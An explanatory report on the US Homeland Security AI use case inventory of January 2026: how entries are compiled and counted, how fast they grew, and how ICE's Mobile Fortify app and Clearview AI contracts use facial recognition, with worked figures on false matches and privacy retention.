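# The US Homeland Security AI inventory of January 2026 and ICE's facial recognition

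## What the inventory is and why Homeland Security publishes it

The DHS AI Use Case Inventory is a public spreadsheet that lists how the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses or plans to use artificial intelligence. Each row is a use case, meaning one agency's use of one AI system for a particular purpose, and the columns hold the agency's answers to a fixed set of questions. The edition of 28 January 2026 (the January inventory) has more than 200 active entries. They range from software that checks photo quality for printed cards to Mobile Fortify, a phone app that immigration officers use to photograph people and search for their faces in government databases.

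DHS is roughly the US equivalent of an interior ministry, although the FBI and the federal prosecutors belong to the Justice Department. Congress created DHS in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, largely out of existing agencies. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staffs the ports of entry and, through the Border Patrol, polices the border between them. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for things like work permits and citizenship, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers.

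Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) works inside the country and has two main branches. Enforcement and Removal Operations arrests, detains and deports people. Homeland Security Investigations investigates smuggling, trafficking, fraud and similar crimes. The same software can do quite different work in the two branches, so it helps to know which one an ICE entry belongs to. In *AI at DHS* (2024), Eric Hysen, then the department's Chief AI Officer, the official who rules on how risky each use is, described an ICE tool that crops faces out of video evidence so that investigators can compare them with federal databases. He specified that Homeland Security Investigations used it for criminal and human rights cases and that it played no part in immigration enforcement.

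Homeland Security published its January inventory during a large immigration enforcement operation in Minneapolis, in which ICE and Border Patrol agents had killed two people in the preceding weeks. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases. The American Civil Liberties Union had sued over stops without suspicion, warrantless arrests and racial profiling, including officers' use of facial recognition.

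### Where the duty to publish comes from

DHS published the inventory on that day because the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI, had set that deadline for the whole government.

The duty to publish an inventory goes back to Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. The text in the Federal Register (2020) gave a council of the agencies' chief information officers 60 days to set a format. Agencies then had 180 days to prepare an inventory of their "non-classified and non-sensitive use cases" and a further 120 days to make it public, and they were to repeat the process every year. The order also set nine principles for government AI, including lawfulness, accuracy and traceability. It told agencies to check their working systems against the order and either fix or retire those that fell short, so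 the inventory began partly as a tool of internal review. DHS has published one since 2022.

A president can revoke an executive order at will. Congress made the inventories harder to abolish by requiring them in the Advancing American AI Act of December 2022, which appears as a note in *Title 40* of the U.S. Code. Section 7225 obliges the director of OMB to require an inventory of "current and planned uses" from the head of each agency, and to have the agencies release it. Agencies need publish only "to the extent practicable", with allowance for sensitive law enforcement and national security information. The Act, as passed, keeps the requirement in force for five years, until about the beginning of 2028, while the executive order has no end date.

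Neither text gives much detail on what an entry should contain; that came from OMB. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum numbered M-24-10, Shalanda Young (2024) told agencies to identify which of their uses could affect people's rights or safety, starting with the 2024 inventory, and to report how they were managing the risks. Young was OMB's director under President Biden, and the memo was based partly on a Biden executive order of October 2023.

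Trump rescinded that order on returning to office in January 2025. The inventories survived because, as Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* pointed out at the time, both statute and Trump's own 2020 order required agencies to publish them. In April 2025, OMB replaced Young's memo with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, or M-25-21, which governs the January inventory. Its tone is very different, with much about removing bureaucratic barriers, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that it keeps the Chief AI Officers, the agency governance boards and the inventories. For a reader of the list, the main change is that a single label, high-impact, replaces the separate labels for rights and safety. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant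 effects on rights or safety.

### What goes on the list and what stays off

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) contains the instructions for the current edition. Agencies had to send their inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post a public version by 28 January 2026. They must include AI they bought or built, whether it stands alone or is part of a larger system. When in doubt, they should list it. A use that an agency has ended stays on the list for one more year, marked as retired.

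The inventory leaves out some uses of AI. The largest exclusion covers national security systems and the intelligence agencies. It applies to part of DHS, because the department's Office of Intelligence and Analysis belongs to the US intelligence community. That office has developed AI tools, including some for analysing Americans' social media posts, and Just Security listed their absence among the inventory's most conspicuous gaps. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless it is meant to develop a particular tool for the agency or the AI significantly influences decisions about individuals.

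Agencies must also report sensitive uses to OMB, but they may withhold from the public whatever the law protects, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. OMB tells agencies to remove only the protected details and publish the rest of the entry, and it forbids them to withhold information to hide inefficiency or violations of law, or to avoid embarrassment. Outsiders have little means of checking whether agencies comply. Young's memo had required agencies to publish totals for the uses they did not list individually. Hysen wrote in 2024 that DHS did not need to publish such totals because every use the memo covered now appeared on the public list, though sometimes without full details. The 2025 instructions call for totals only where an agency has waived a safeguard for a withheld use, and they do not require DHS to publish how many uses it has withheld.

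Agencies may report ordinary office uses of AI together on a separate list. OMB names 20 such uses, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents, sorting email, booking travel and unlocking a phone with one's face. The separate list gives much less detail than the main inventory. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), from a small federal tribunal called OSHRC, has columns for whether the agency uses AI for each purpose, which product it uses and roughly how many people have it, and little else. If a use on this list turns out to be high-impact, the agency must give it a full entry.

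Some tools could go on either list. Writing computer code with AI is one of the 20 office uses, yet FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found an AI coding assistant from the data company Palantir among ICE's individual entries. Two agencies with the same AI tools can therefore report different numbers of use cases if they sort those tools differently.

### The editions so far

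| Date | Edition | What is in it |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2023 inventory | 67 use cases |
| 16 December 2024 | 2024 inventory | 158 active use cases, and the first labels for effects on rights and safety |
| July 2025 | Revision of the 2024 inventory | Updated entries under the old labels |
| 28 January 2026 | 2025 inventory (the January inventory) | More than 200 active use cases, and the first high-impact labels |
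| 12 June 2026, posted in mid-July | Revised 2025 inventory (the June update) | New answers on safeguards, with some entries reclassified, retired or deleted |

The names are confusing because Homeland Security published the "2025" inventory in January 2026, and the July 2025 version is a revision of the 2024 inventory. Most statements about growth compare the January inventory with that July revision.

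The department changed how it compiled the inventory for 2024, so the jump from 67 to 158 doesn't measure how much its use of AI grew. Hysen explained that earlier editions had included ideas that nobody carried out and some technology that was not AI. Staff removed or relabelled those entries and merged near-duplicates, which lowered the count. The count also rose because staff searched for uses that earlier editions had missed and OMB had begun to demand wider disclosure. By then, Congress's audit office had found most agencies' inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

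Comparisons across the change of administration must also account for different terms. The *Glossary* of the DHS AI Explorer, an independent tool for searching the inventory, compares them. The July 2025 revision has five stages of development, from "Initiated" to "Retired", and the January inventory has four with different names. A label may differ between the two only because the form changed.

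DHS updated the inventory in June because high-impact tools had to have their safeguards in place by 3 April 2026, and OMB had told agencies to update their inventories accordingly. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that DHS had filled in most of the missing answers about safeguards but had also made changes without giving a reason. Anyone quoting an entry should give the date of the version.

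### How to read an entry

OMB's form for 2025 has 32 fields, by a simple count. Twenty-three can apply to any use case, and the other nine are about safeguards. The 2024 edition of the DHS inventory had 54 fields, up from 17 the year before.

People who apply online to USCIS for a work permit upload a portrait, which the agency prints on the card. Software called ELIS Photo Card Validation checks whether the portrait is good enough to print. ELIS is the agency's electronic case system.

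In the first substantial fields, the agency describes in free text what problem the AI should solve, what benefits it expects and what the system puts out. In this case the problem is that some portraits are too poor to print, and the obvious benefit is that applicants find out while they can still replace the picture. The output is an alert. According to Hysen, applicants may send a better photo or ignore the alert, and the alert has no effect on whether USCIS grants the permit. In the first two answers, the agency justifies having the tool. The answer about output deserves the closest reading because the risk classification depends on what the software produces and what officials then do with it.

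Each entry also lists the tool's stage as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. Pre-deployment means the agency is still developing or buying the tool, a pilot is a limited trial, and deployed means in regular use. Tools in these three stages are the active use cases. A date field shows when the pilot or regular operation began.

In another group of fields, the agency states whether it bought the tool from a vendor, had it built under contract or made it in-house, and names any vendor. It also reports whether the system has an authorization to operate, which is a security approval for an IT system and doesn't show that the AI is accurate. Then it describes the data used to train or test the model. This description can be short for commercial products. FedScoop reports that the inventory entry for a Palantir tool that sorts the tips ICE receives says the tool runs on commercially available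 language models without training on agency data, but that note doesn't identify the data the models were trained on.

The inventory has a multiple-choice question about whether the use involves identifying information that the agency holds, and a space for a link to the privacy impact assessment, a public document on how a system collects and shares such information. In the assessment for the photo check, USCIS explains that the software uses points in and around the face to check whether the picture meets the requirements for printing cards. Another field records whether the model takes demographic variables, such as age or sex, as inputs.

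The classification field has three possible answers: high-impact, not high-impact, and "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". The third exists because OMB presumes that whole categories of use are high-impact until the agency decides otherwise. An agency might want that option for a case like the photo check, which fell into a presumed category under the 2024 rules because it analyses faces and is a step in getting a government service. Hysen removed it from that category, reasoning that the software plays no part in the decision on the permit. The January inventory has a column for such reasoning.

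The last nine fields cover safeguards such as testing before deployment, continued monitoring and whether an affected person can appeal. They are required only for deployed, high-impact uses. A blank is therefore normal for something like the photo check, but a blank or an "in progress" is significant for a face-scanning app that officers already use on the street.

### What facial recognition does

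The photo check examines a face without identifying the person, whereas facial recognition, in the sense relevant to Mobile Fortify, is meant to establish identity by comparing faces.

The software first finds the face in the picture and aligns it to a standard position. A neural network then converts the face into a template, a list of typically several hundred numbers. The individual numbers do not correspond to tangible features such as the length of a nose. Developers train the network on a great many photos until two pictures of the same person tend to produce similar lists and pictures of different people tend to produce dissimilar ones.

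To compare two templates $a$ and $b$, the software calculates a similarity score. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. If $s$ reaches a threshold $t$, the system reports a match.

Any choice of the threshold $t$ leads to some errors, because a blurred photo of the right person can score lower than a clear photo of someone who looks similar. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. A "match" is a score above the threshold that the operator or vendor chose, and its reliability depends on the photos, the network and that threshold.

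Facial recognition systems also differ in how many faces they compare. One-to-one matching tests a claimed identity, as when a phone checks whether the person holding it is its owner, or a border gate compares a traveller with the photo in a passport. One-to-many matching starts without a claimed identity and compares the new face with every template in a database, returning the closest match or matches. Immigration Impact gives the example of a CBP intake system in the 2024 inventory, which matches people against the agency's photo repositories and helps agents recognise those they have apprehended before.

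One-to-many searches are harder to get right, for a reason that is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that a single comparison between two different people produces a false match with probability $p$, and that the database holds $N$ people, none of whom is the person in the photo. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If $p$ is one in a million, a one-to-one check almost never produces a false match, but searching a database of a million people at the same threshold has about a 63% chance of producing at least one. These figures are only an illustration, because real comparisons are not independent and operators can raise the threshold for large databases, which causes more missed matches. Still, an error rate from one-to-one tests does not directly apply to a search of millions of records, and if the person in front of the camera is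 not in the database, any match is false.

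## How many use cases there are, how fast they grew and how many involve faces

Early reports on the January inventory differ on its size. FedScoop wrote of "200-plus" active use cases. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, gave 209, and Hendrix gave 238 in all. Most of the difference comes from retired tools.

FedScoop broke the active use cases down by risk label, and Hendrix did the same for the whole list. Subtracting one from the other gives the entries that are on the list but not active:

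| | High-impact | Not high-impact | Presumed high-impact but determined not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries (Hendrix) | 55 | 134 | 49 | 238 |
| Active entries (FedScoop) | 51 | 108 | 46 | 205 |
| Difference | 4 | 26 | 3 | 33 |

Retired uses stay on the list for a year, so the 33 should be tools that DHS has stopped using. None of these outlets gives a number of retired entries to check this against. However, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside register built from OMB's government-wide file, which includes retired uses, also has 238 entries for DHS. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) therefore can't be right that all 238 are "being deployed across the agency". Going by the labels, most of the retired uses were low-stakes.

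MeriTalk reports 209 active projects, but its breakdown by stage is the same as FedScoop's (51, 108 and 46), which adds up to 205. The other four entries may have no stage filled in. Counting everything not marked retired would include them, while counting only pre-deployment, pilot and deployed entries would leave them out. This is a guess, though blank stages are common in the federal data (AI Analytics' totals by stage cover 3,273 of 3,611 entries). The number 205 is safer to use because its parts add up.

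### How fast the list grew

FedScoop puts the increase in active use cases since July 2025 at "nearly 37%" but doesn't give the July total. Working backwards,

$$\frac{205}{1.37} \approx 150.$$

Hendrix puts growth over the same period at "almost 40%". That may be a looser rounding of the same figure, or it may come from the higher count of active uses, since 209 divided by 150 is 1.39. Either way, the July base is about 150. Dividing the full 238 by 150 would give growth of 59%, which is wrong because the 238 includes retired tools and the July count does not.

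The growth rate also depends on the starting date. DHS had 158 active use cases in December 2024, slightly more than in July 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025), which logs changes in immigration policy, cites a report by the American Immigration Council that DHS made some programmes "inactive" in its summer 2025 update. The rise to 205 is about 30% over 13 months if measured from December 2024, and 37% over about six months if measured from July.

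Reports also differ on how many of the new entries are ICE's. FedScoop counts 25 since July and Hendrix counts 24, but neither shows how it matched the old list with the new one. A single renamed ICE tool would be enough to explain the difference, if one count treated it as new and the other did not. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), which covers the whole government's inventories, ran into the same problem. It matched entries by agency and name because some agencies' entries have no lasting ID.

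When DHS posted its June update in mid-July, FedScoop found that the department had retired four entries and deleted one, a TSA assistant that helped staff sort customers' questions. Unless DHS also added entries, about 200 remain active.

### Which agencies the entries belong to

CBP has 83 of the 238 entries and ICE has 51, together more than half. Nextgov/FCW reports that ICE's number nearly doubled in a year, which fits with 25 of the 51 entries being new. Immigration Impact counted 23 active uses at ICE, 59 at CBP and 18 at USCIS in the 2024 inventory, but these figures aren't directly comparable with the 51 and 83 because they cover only active uses.

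Law enforcement is the most common purpose, with 86 entries: 49 at CBP, 29 at ICE and 8 elsewhere in the department. Brookings puts this at 36% of the DHS list (86 of 238). MeriTalk reports the same 86 out of 209 active uses, which would be 41%. Both counts can be right only if none of the retired tools was for law enforcement.

The label describes a tool's purpose, so many entries from law enforcement agencies don't carry it, including 22 of ICE's 51. Labeled entries are much more likely to be high-impact. Nextgov/FCW counts 35 high-impact uses among the 86 labeled entries, or 41%. That leaves 20 among the other 152, or 13%.

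Growth in this category is hard to measure because, according to Nextgov/FCW, the categories were structured differently in 2024. That year's inventory had 70 entries under "law and justice", seven of them already retired.

### What the growth consists of

Some of the new entries are new tools. In January 2026, the month DHS published the list, ICE began using a résumé screener that scores job applicants with OpenAI's GPT-4. Others are tools that officers already had and DHS listed late. Mobile Fortify counts as new since July 2025, but the agencies began using it in May 2025, according to their own entries.

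Late disclosure could explain much of the growth at ICE. According to Lawfare, internal records that three advocacy groups sued for show that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because an internal list of tools may not follow OMB's definition of a use case. Still, if 42 is roughly right, ICE's use of AI grew much less between 2024 and 2026 than its inventory entries did.

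Other changes reduce the count. The separate list of common office tools was new for 2025. According to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*, DHS used it for products such as transcription, summarising and scheduling software from Microsoft, Adobe and Nuance. If any of those tools had its own entry in 2024, moving it to the other list reduced the main total. The American Immigration Council also says, in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, that DHS and ICE moved the functions of the programmes marked inactive in 2025 into larger platforms from companies such as Palantir and Clearview AI. In that case, several entries could disappear while officers kept all the same abilities.

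A count also gives every entry the same weight. A trial with 15 users adds one, as would an app that officers had used 100,000 times. ICE's Hurricane Score and the résumé screener each added one to the January total. The Hurricane Score, which rated how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending, had been in use since February 2019. The résumé screener was about six months old in July 2026, when DHS posted the update that listed both as retired.

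A use case listed as "active" isn't necessarily in regular use. Brookings found that nearly 60% of federal use cases with a known stage were still in pilot or pre-deployment. The listed stage can also be out of date. In January, ICE listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as pre-deployment, but in the update posted in July it gave the tool's start date as June 2025.

### How this compares with the rest of the government

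Growth figures for the whole government also depend on the base. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a rise of 105%, from 1,757 use cases in 2024 to 3,611. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives a rise of nearly 70% to about the same total. The 2024 inventory ultimately had 2,133 use cases, and the increase from that number to 3,611 is 69%.

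NASA accounts for much of the government-wide rise. Its inventory went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. NASA had started to report research and development projects that it previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the rise is about 51%.

FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports a 31% rise at the Justice Department and gives a total of 315 entries, 188 of them active. The 31% seems to compare all entries, not just active ones, because the Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* (2025) had 241 entries for 2024. The FBI, which is part of the Justice Department, went from 19 to 50.

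None of these rates is strictly comparable with the 37% at DHS, which covers active uses over a shorter period, but they give no reason to think that DHS was adding entries unusually fast. DHS stands out more for the kind of AI it lists. It has under 7% of all federal entries but 12% of the high-impact ones, and 49 of the 110 entries across the government that an agency presumed high-impact and then determined were not. DHS has 86 law enforcement entries and Justice has 170, which together make up about nine-tenths of the federal AI uses in that category.

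### Entries that involve faces

MeriTalk counts 38 biometric use cases at DHS, about two-thirds of them at CBP or ICE. Thirty involve faces, and the rest include fingerprint and voice recognition. Hendrix finds "at least 23" that use facial recognition, face matching or related identification.

The counts probably differ because MeriTalk and Hendrix defined facial recognition differently. MeriTalk's 30 include software that detects a face or analyses a picture of one without identifying anybody. Hendrix's 23 include the USCIS photo check for work permits. So fewer than 30 tools, and possibly fewer than 23, can put a name to an unknown face.

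The entries also overlap. Mobile Fortify has two, one for CBP and one for ICE. Biometric Update points out that the app sends its pictures to matching systems that CBP manages and also uses to check travellers. An error in a shared system could therefore affect several use cases at once.

These counts don't show how fast the use of facial recognition grew. The nearest earlier figure is from December 2024, when Hysen said that roughly half of the department's 29 deployed rights- or safety-impacting uses involved recognising or capturing faces, according to FedScoop's *Department of Homeland Security reveals nearly 160 ways it’s using AI*. That is about 15 uses, excluding pilots, tools in development and anything DHS considered low-risk.

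Many of the face entries are for checking travellers. CBP's traveller identity systems do one-to-one and one-to-many matching, and CBP lists them as deployed and high-impact. A newer entry, CBP Link, also verifies identity by face in real time. According to Biometric Update's *What are the different DHS agencies deploying biometrics at U.S. borders*, CBP offers face comparison at 36 seaports and claims the technology has cut the time to disembark from a cruise ship by 30%.

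TSA does something similar in airport screening, where its PreCheck programme compares a passenger's face with one that the passenger enrolled earlier. In a January 2025 report quoted in Biometric Update's *DHS releases comprehensive report on use of face biometric systems*, DHS said its fully operational systems of this kind, such as ID checks for travellers, worked more than 99% of the time on average. The report covers taking pictures of faces as well as matching them, so "worked" doesn't necessarily mean a correct match. The figure also shouldn't be applied to a blurry video frame, because a passenger at a checkpoint normally stands still, looks at the camera and wants to be recognised.

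Besides the photo check, USCIS has a more consequential tool for immigration benefits. Its officers search the Consular Consolidated Database, which stores visa applicants' data, and use facial recognition to look for fraud. A match there could lead officers to ask whether someone has applied before under another name, which the photo check cannot do.

Mobile Fortify is the main example of identification on the street. ICE also has a check-in tool, listed in 2024, that uses facial recognition to confirm who is checking in. This tool doesn't clearly belong to any of these groups.

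In criminal investigations, the person in the picture is usually absent and may not know about the search. The 2024 inventory listed an ICE tool for identifying victims of child exploitation and a facial recognition service for other cases. In the January inventory, Nextgov/FCW found a set of three ICE services meant to save investigators from "manually searching for images" online. ICE says one high-impact tool helps its agents find photographs or profiles they "might not otherwise find".

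### Clearview AI and searches of internet photos

Clearview AI, the best-known company in this business, collects pictures from the public internet and sells searches of them. Police normally search for a face among mugshots or official documents, but Clearview's customers search pictures that people or their friends have posted. A person can therefore appear in the results without ever having dealt with the government.

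ICE (2024) explains how its investigators use such services in records released to the Electronic Privacy Information Center under the Freedom of Information Act. Homeland Security Investigations sends an image to another government agency or to a vendor such as Clearview. The recipient searches its own collection and returns a list of possible matches, which investigators can use as leads. Each vendor has its own algorithms and procedures for judging how likely a match is, so investigators depend on a score that ICE did not design.

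The size of the collection makes a list of candidates more or less unavoidable. ICE's 2025 contract documents mention more than 50 billion facial images. If the software had only a one in a billion chance of wrongly matching a face with any given picture of someone else, a search of 50 billion pictures would still produce about 50 false matches on average:

$$10^{-9} \times 5 \times 10^{10} = 50.$$

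The error rate here is made up, and Clearview can rank the results and cut the list short. But someone still has to investigate before treating the top result as the right person.

The main contracts are as follows:

| Date | Buyer | Value | Purpose or scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ICE, Dallas office | $224,000 | Child exploitation suspects |
| 2021 | ICE | $2.3 million over three years | Wider access across the agency |
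| September 2025 | ICE, Homeland Security Investigations | $3.75 million committed, $9.225 million maximum | Child exploitation and assaults on officers |
| February 2026 (announced) | CBP, intelligence division | $225,000 | 15 licences |

Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract* gives the history of the ICE contracts. Press reports value the 2025 contract at $3.8 million, nearly $4 million or $9.2 million, but all three figures refer to a single award, dated 5 September. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* reports that ICE committed $3,750,000 and that the total could reach $9,225,000. Biometric Update mentions three possible one-year extensions, but the order as signed can run only to 4 September 2027, one year past its initial term. ICE bought the service without competition, citing Clearview's "unique proprietary capabilities".

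The purpose of the 2025 contract matters more than its price. Child exploitation is the strongest case for a tool like this, because an investigator may have only a picture of an unknown child, and identifying the child quickly can lead to a rescue. Using it to investigate assaults on officers is harder to justify. 404 Media notes that the authorities have repeatedly accused members of the public of attacking immigration officers, only for prosecutors to drop or reduce the charges. A search based on such an accusation could identify a protester who had done nothing wrong.

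CBP's purchase of Clearview AI licences is small, at about $15,000 per licence, but its stated purpose is broader: to equip analysts at the National Targeting Center, which looks for threats among passengers and goods entering or leaving the country. FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen ‘tactical targeting,’ ‘counter-network analysis’ with Clearview AI* reports that the contract is planned to start in September 2026 and covers a database of more than 60 billion images. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project interprets the contract as making facial recognition part of the analysts' daily intelligence work, rather than reserving it for particular investigations.

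CBP had already begun a Clearview pilot in 2025, which has its own entry in the inventory. In that entry, CBP says that it takes no enforcement action "based solely on the leads generated by this tool" and that staff investigate every potential identification. A Clearview result can still determine whom CBP investigates.

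## How Mobile Fortify identifies a person and how reliable it is

Mobile Fortify lets an officer run a face search from a phone. Like a Clearview search, it compares one picture with a very large number of others, but these pictures come from government records and the person is usually standing in front of the officer. The officer may have minutes to decide whether to make an arrest based on the result, whereas an investigator can spend days checking a result from Clearview.

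### One scan, step by step

Much of what the public knows about Mobile Fortify comes from its privacy threshold analysis. DHS agencies use this internal form to describe a new system, and privacy officers use it to decide whether the system needs a fuller assessment. ICE and CBP completed the form in February 2025. 404 Media later obtained it through a public records request, and Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* covers it in detail.

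According to the form, officers take a photograph when they encounter "an individual or associates of that individual", so they may also photograph people who are merely with ICE's target. The phone sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, which CBP runs mainly to check travellers' faces at airports and borders. Matching software from the Japanese company NEC, which does not run on the phone, then compares the face with stored photographs.

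If the software finds a match, the phone shows biographic details, which can include a name, date of birth, family relationships and Alien Registration Number (which identifies a noncitizen's immigration file). It may also show the person's "possible" citizenship status and whether the person may have overstayed a visa. *Mobile Fortify* (2026), by the advocacy group Just Futures Law, also lists immigration judges' decisions, including any deportation order.

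If the face search finds nothing, the officer can photograph the person's fingers. The app submits these "contactless" fingerprints to the Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT), which holds records on more than 270 million people, according to Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union. The officer can also photograph an identity document, and software reads its text for further checks. Castillo's *Eyes Everywhere* describes a function called "Super Query" that reportedly also searches data on vehicles, addresses and travel.

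CBP already used this order, face first and fingerprints second, at airports. DHS's *Traveler Verification Service*, a privacy assessment, describes how officers at departure gates took a foreign traveller's fingerprints with a handheld device when the face search failed, and looked them up in IDENT. But CBP has a good idea of who should be at the gate, because a departing passenger has a passport and is on the airline's list, while an officer on the street may have only the person's face.

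Outsiders still don't know whose details the app can show. Just Futures Law points out that DHS says the app shows biographic information when a face matches a photo on a "Fortify the Border Hotlist", but doesn't explain who is on that list. The group also cites reports that the app has shown agents that someone was a US citizen, which suggests that it can return citizens' records too.

### What the inventory entries disclose

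DHS first officially named NEC as the company behind the matching in its January inventory, Biometric Update noted. Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app is new* reports that British police have used NEC's NeoFace software since 2023 for the same kind of check, in which an officer decides on the spot to scan somebody.

ICE's entry, DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, dates the start of use to 20 May 2025, and CBP's entry gives the same month. CBP deals with NEC and runs the matching models, and the app "simply displays the results to ICE users". ICE states that it did not train, test or evaluate the models and refers readers to CBP's entry for details.

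ICE's entry gives no accuracy figure for the photographs its officers take. Relying on another agency's tests can be reasonable, but CBP built the service for travellers who pose for a fixed camera. ICE listed the testing that should come before deployment as still in progress eight months after its officers began using the app.

In an email that leaked in June 2025, ICE told its deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Identifying an unknown person requires a one-to-many search, which has a higher risk of false matches than one-to-one matching. ICE describes the app's purpose as "confirming individuals’ identities in the field", which sounds like one-to-one matching.

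### How many records and how many scans

Published figures for the size of the database range from 200 million to 1.2 billion images. The lower figure comes from the app's user manuals, according to Straight Arrow News' *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. The higher one comes from federal records and counts the face images in the government databases behind the app, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Both figures could be correct, since a database can hold many more pictures than a single scan searches, and DHS may have connected more sources after it wrote the manuals.

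The number of scans is also known only roughly. In a lawsuit of 12 January 2026, Illinois and Chicago alleged that ICE had used the app in the field more than 100,000 times. That is an average of at least 420 scans a day over the 237 days since 20 May 2025. 404 Media's *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (2026) gives a later figure of more than 200,000, which people at a border security conference said they had heard from Matthew Elliston, an ICE official. If both figures are right, the total doubled in less than five months.

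These are counts of uses, so an officer who photographs one person three times may add three to the total. Neither figure comes with the number of matches or the number of incorrect matches.

### What happens to the photographs

People can't opt out of a scan. In the threshold analysis, the agencies wrote that ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent", and officers give no privacy notice when they take the picture. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* first made the document public. Under the document's retention rule, CBP keeps the photographs, including those of US citizens, for 15 years.

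The rule applies even if the search finds no match, so the government still stores the picture and location of a citizen whom the app fails to recognise. CBP keeps these records in the Automated Targeting System, which it also uses to assess people crossing the border. Biometric Update says a 15-year retention period is more usual for border crossings than for street encounters.

The agencies' privacy officers concluded in the threshold analysis that the app "requires a Privacy Impact Assessment and a System of Records Notice". The notice is a public announcement, under the Privacy Act of 1974, that an agency keeps a particular set of records on individuals. But ICE has published neither document specifically for the app. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and other groups explained in a letter that the same officers had also decided that the existing documents were "sufficient".

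That decision has some justification, since the app keeps no records on the phone and the CBP service that does the matching has its own assessment. But the assessment that ICE cites for its part of the work is weaker support. It dates from May 2019 and covers ICE's Enforcement Integrated Database. Biometric Update objects that it deals with the biometrics of people ICE already knows, while officers can use Mobile Fortify on people who have never had any contact with ICE. People could not learn from the 2019 assessment that ICE might photograph them on the street or that CBP would keep the picture into the 2040s.

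Castillo reports that DHS told the Washington Post the app operates under "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on access, use and retention. Keeping every photograph for 15 years, whether or not it matches anyone, does not seem like a strict limit on retention.

DHS officials have repeatedly denied having a database of protesters. But Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged at a congressional hearing in June 2026 that the department had used facial recognition on protesters, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*. Mullin said it had identified people at protests in Newark, New Jersey, who had also been at protests in Oregon. To do that, the department must have retained some record of who was at the Oregon protests. In an April letter to members of Congress, which NPR (2026) made public, ICE's then acting director, Todd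 Lyons, described the agency as having wide latitude to collect information on people it suspects of offences such as interfering with its operations.

### Why a match is only a lead

A face search can work in two ways, according to *Face Recognition* (2026) by Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition testing at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. In an "investigation", the software ranks the stored faces by similarity and returns the top few, however low their scores. In an "identification", it returns only candidates that score above a threshold, and may return none.

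In Grother's example, the most similar face scores 3.142 and the next scores 2.998. The operator sees only the first if the threshold is 3.0, but has to judge between up to eight candidates if there is no threshold.

Mobile Fortify probably uses some kind of similarity threshold, because falling back on fingerprints makes sense only if a face search can end without a match. ICE doesn't state the threshold in its inventory entry. Two pictures that score above it could show the same person, twins or two strangers. ICE describes the output as "possible matches".

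NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the software often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones, so a human had to decide. The software has improved greatly since, but poor photographs can still produce doubtful scores.

For reasons like these, police departments commonly say they use face recognition only to generate leads and that officers must confirm identity in some other way. Stanley notes that officers have not always followed this rule and have arrested and jailed innocent people, and that nearly all of the known victims were Black.

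Even when the app identifies the right person, it can give the officer the wrong immigration status, because the status comes from a file that may be inaccurate or out of date. For example, the file may not show that someone became a citizen after DHS took the stored photo.

### How the number of pictures affects false matches

As with Clearview, the expected number of false matches is the number of pictures searched times the false match rate per comparison, $p$. The table gives this number for searches of three sizes. The values of $p$ are invented and are not estimates of NEC's accuracy.

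| Pictures searched | False matches per search if $p$ is 1 in 100 million | False matches per search if $p$ is 1 in 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 12 | 1.2 |
| 200 million | 2 | 0.2 |
| 12 million | 0.12 | 0.012 |

With the smaller value of $p$, a search of all 1.2 billion pictures would produce slightly more than one false match on average, while a search of 12 million would produce a false match about once every 83 times. A higher threshold would reduce $p$ further but miss more true matches.

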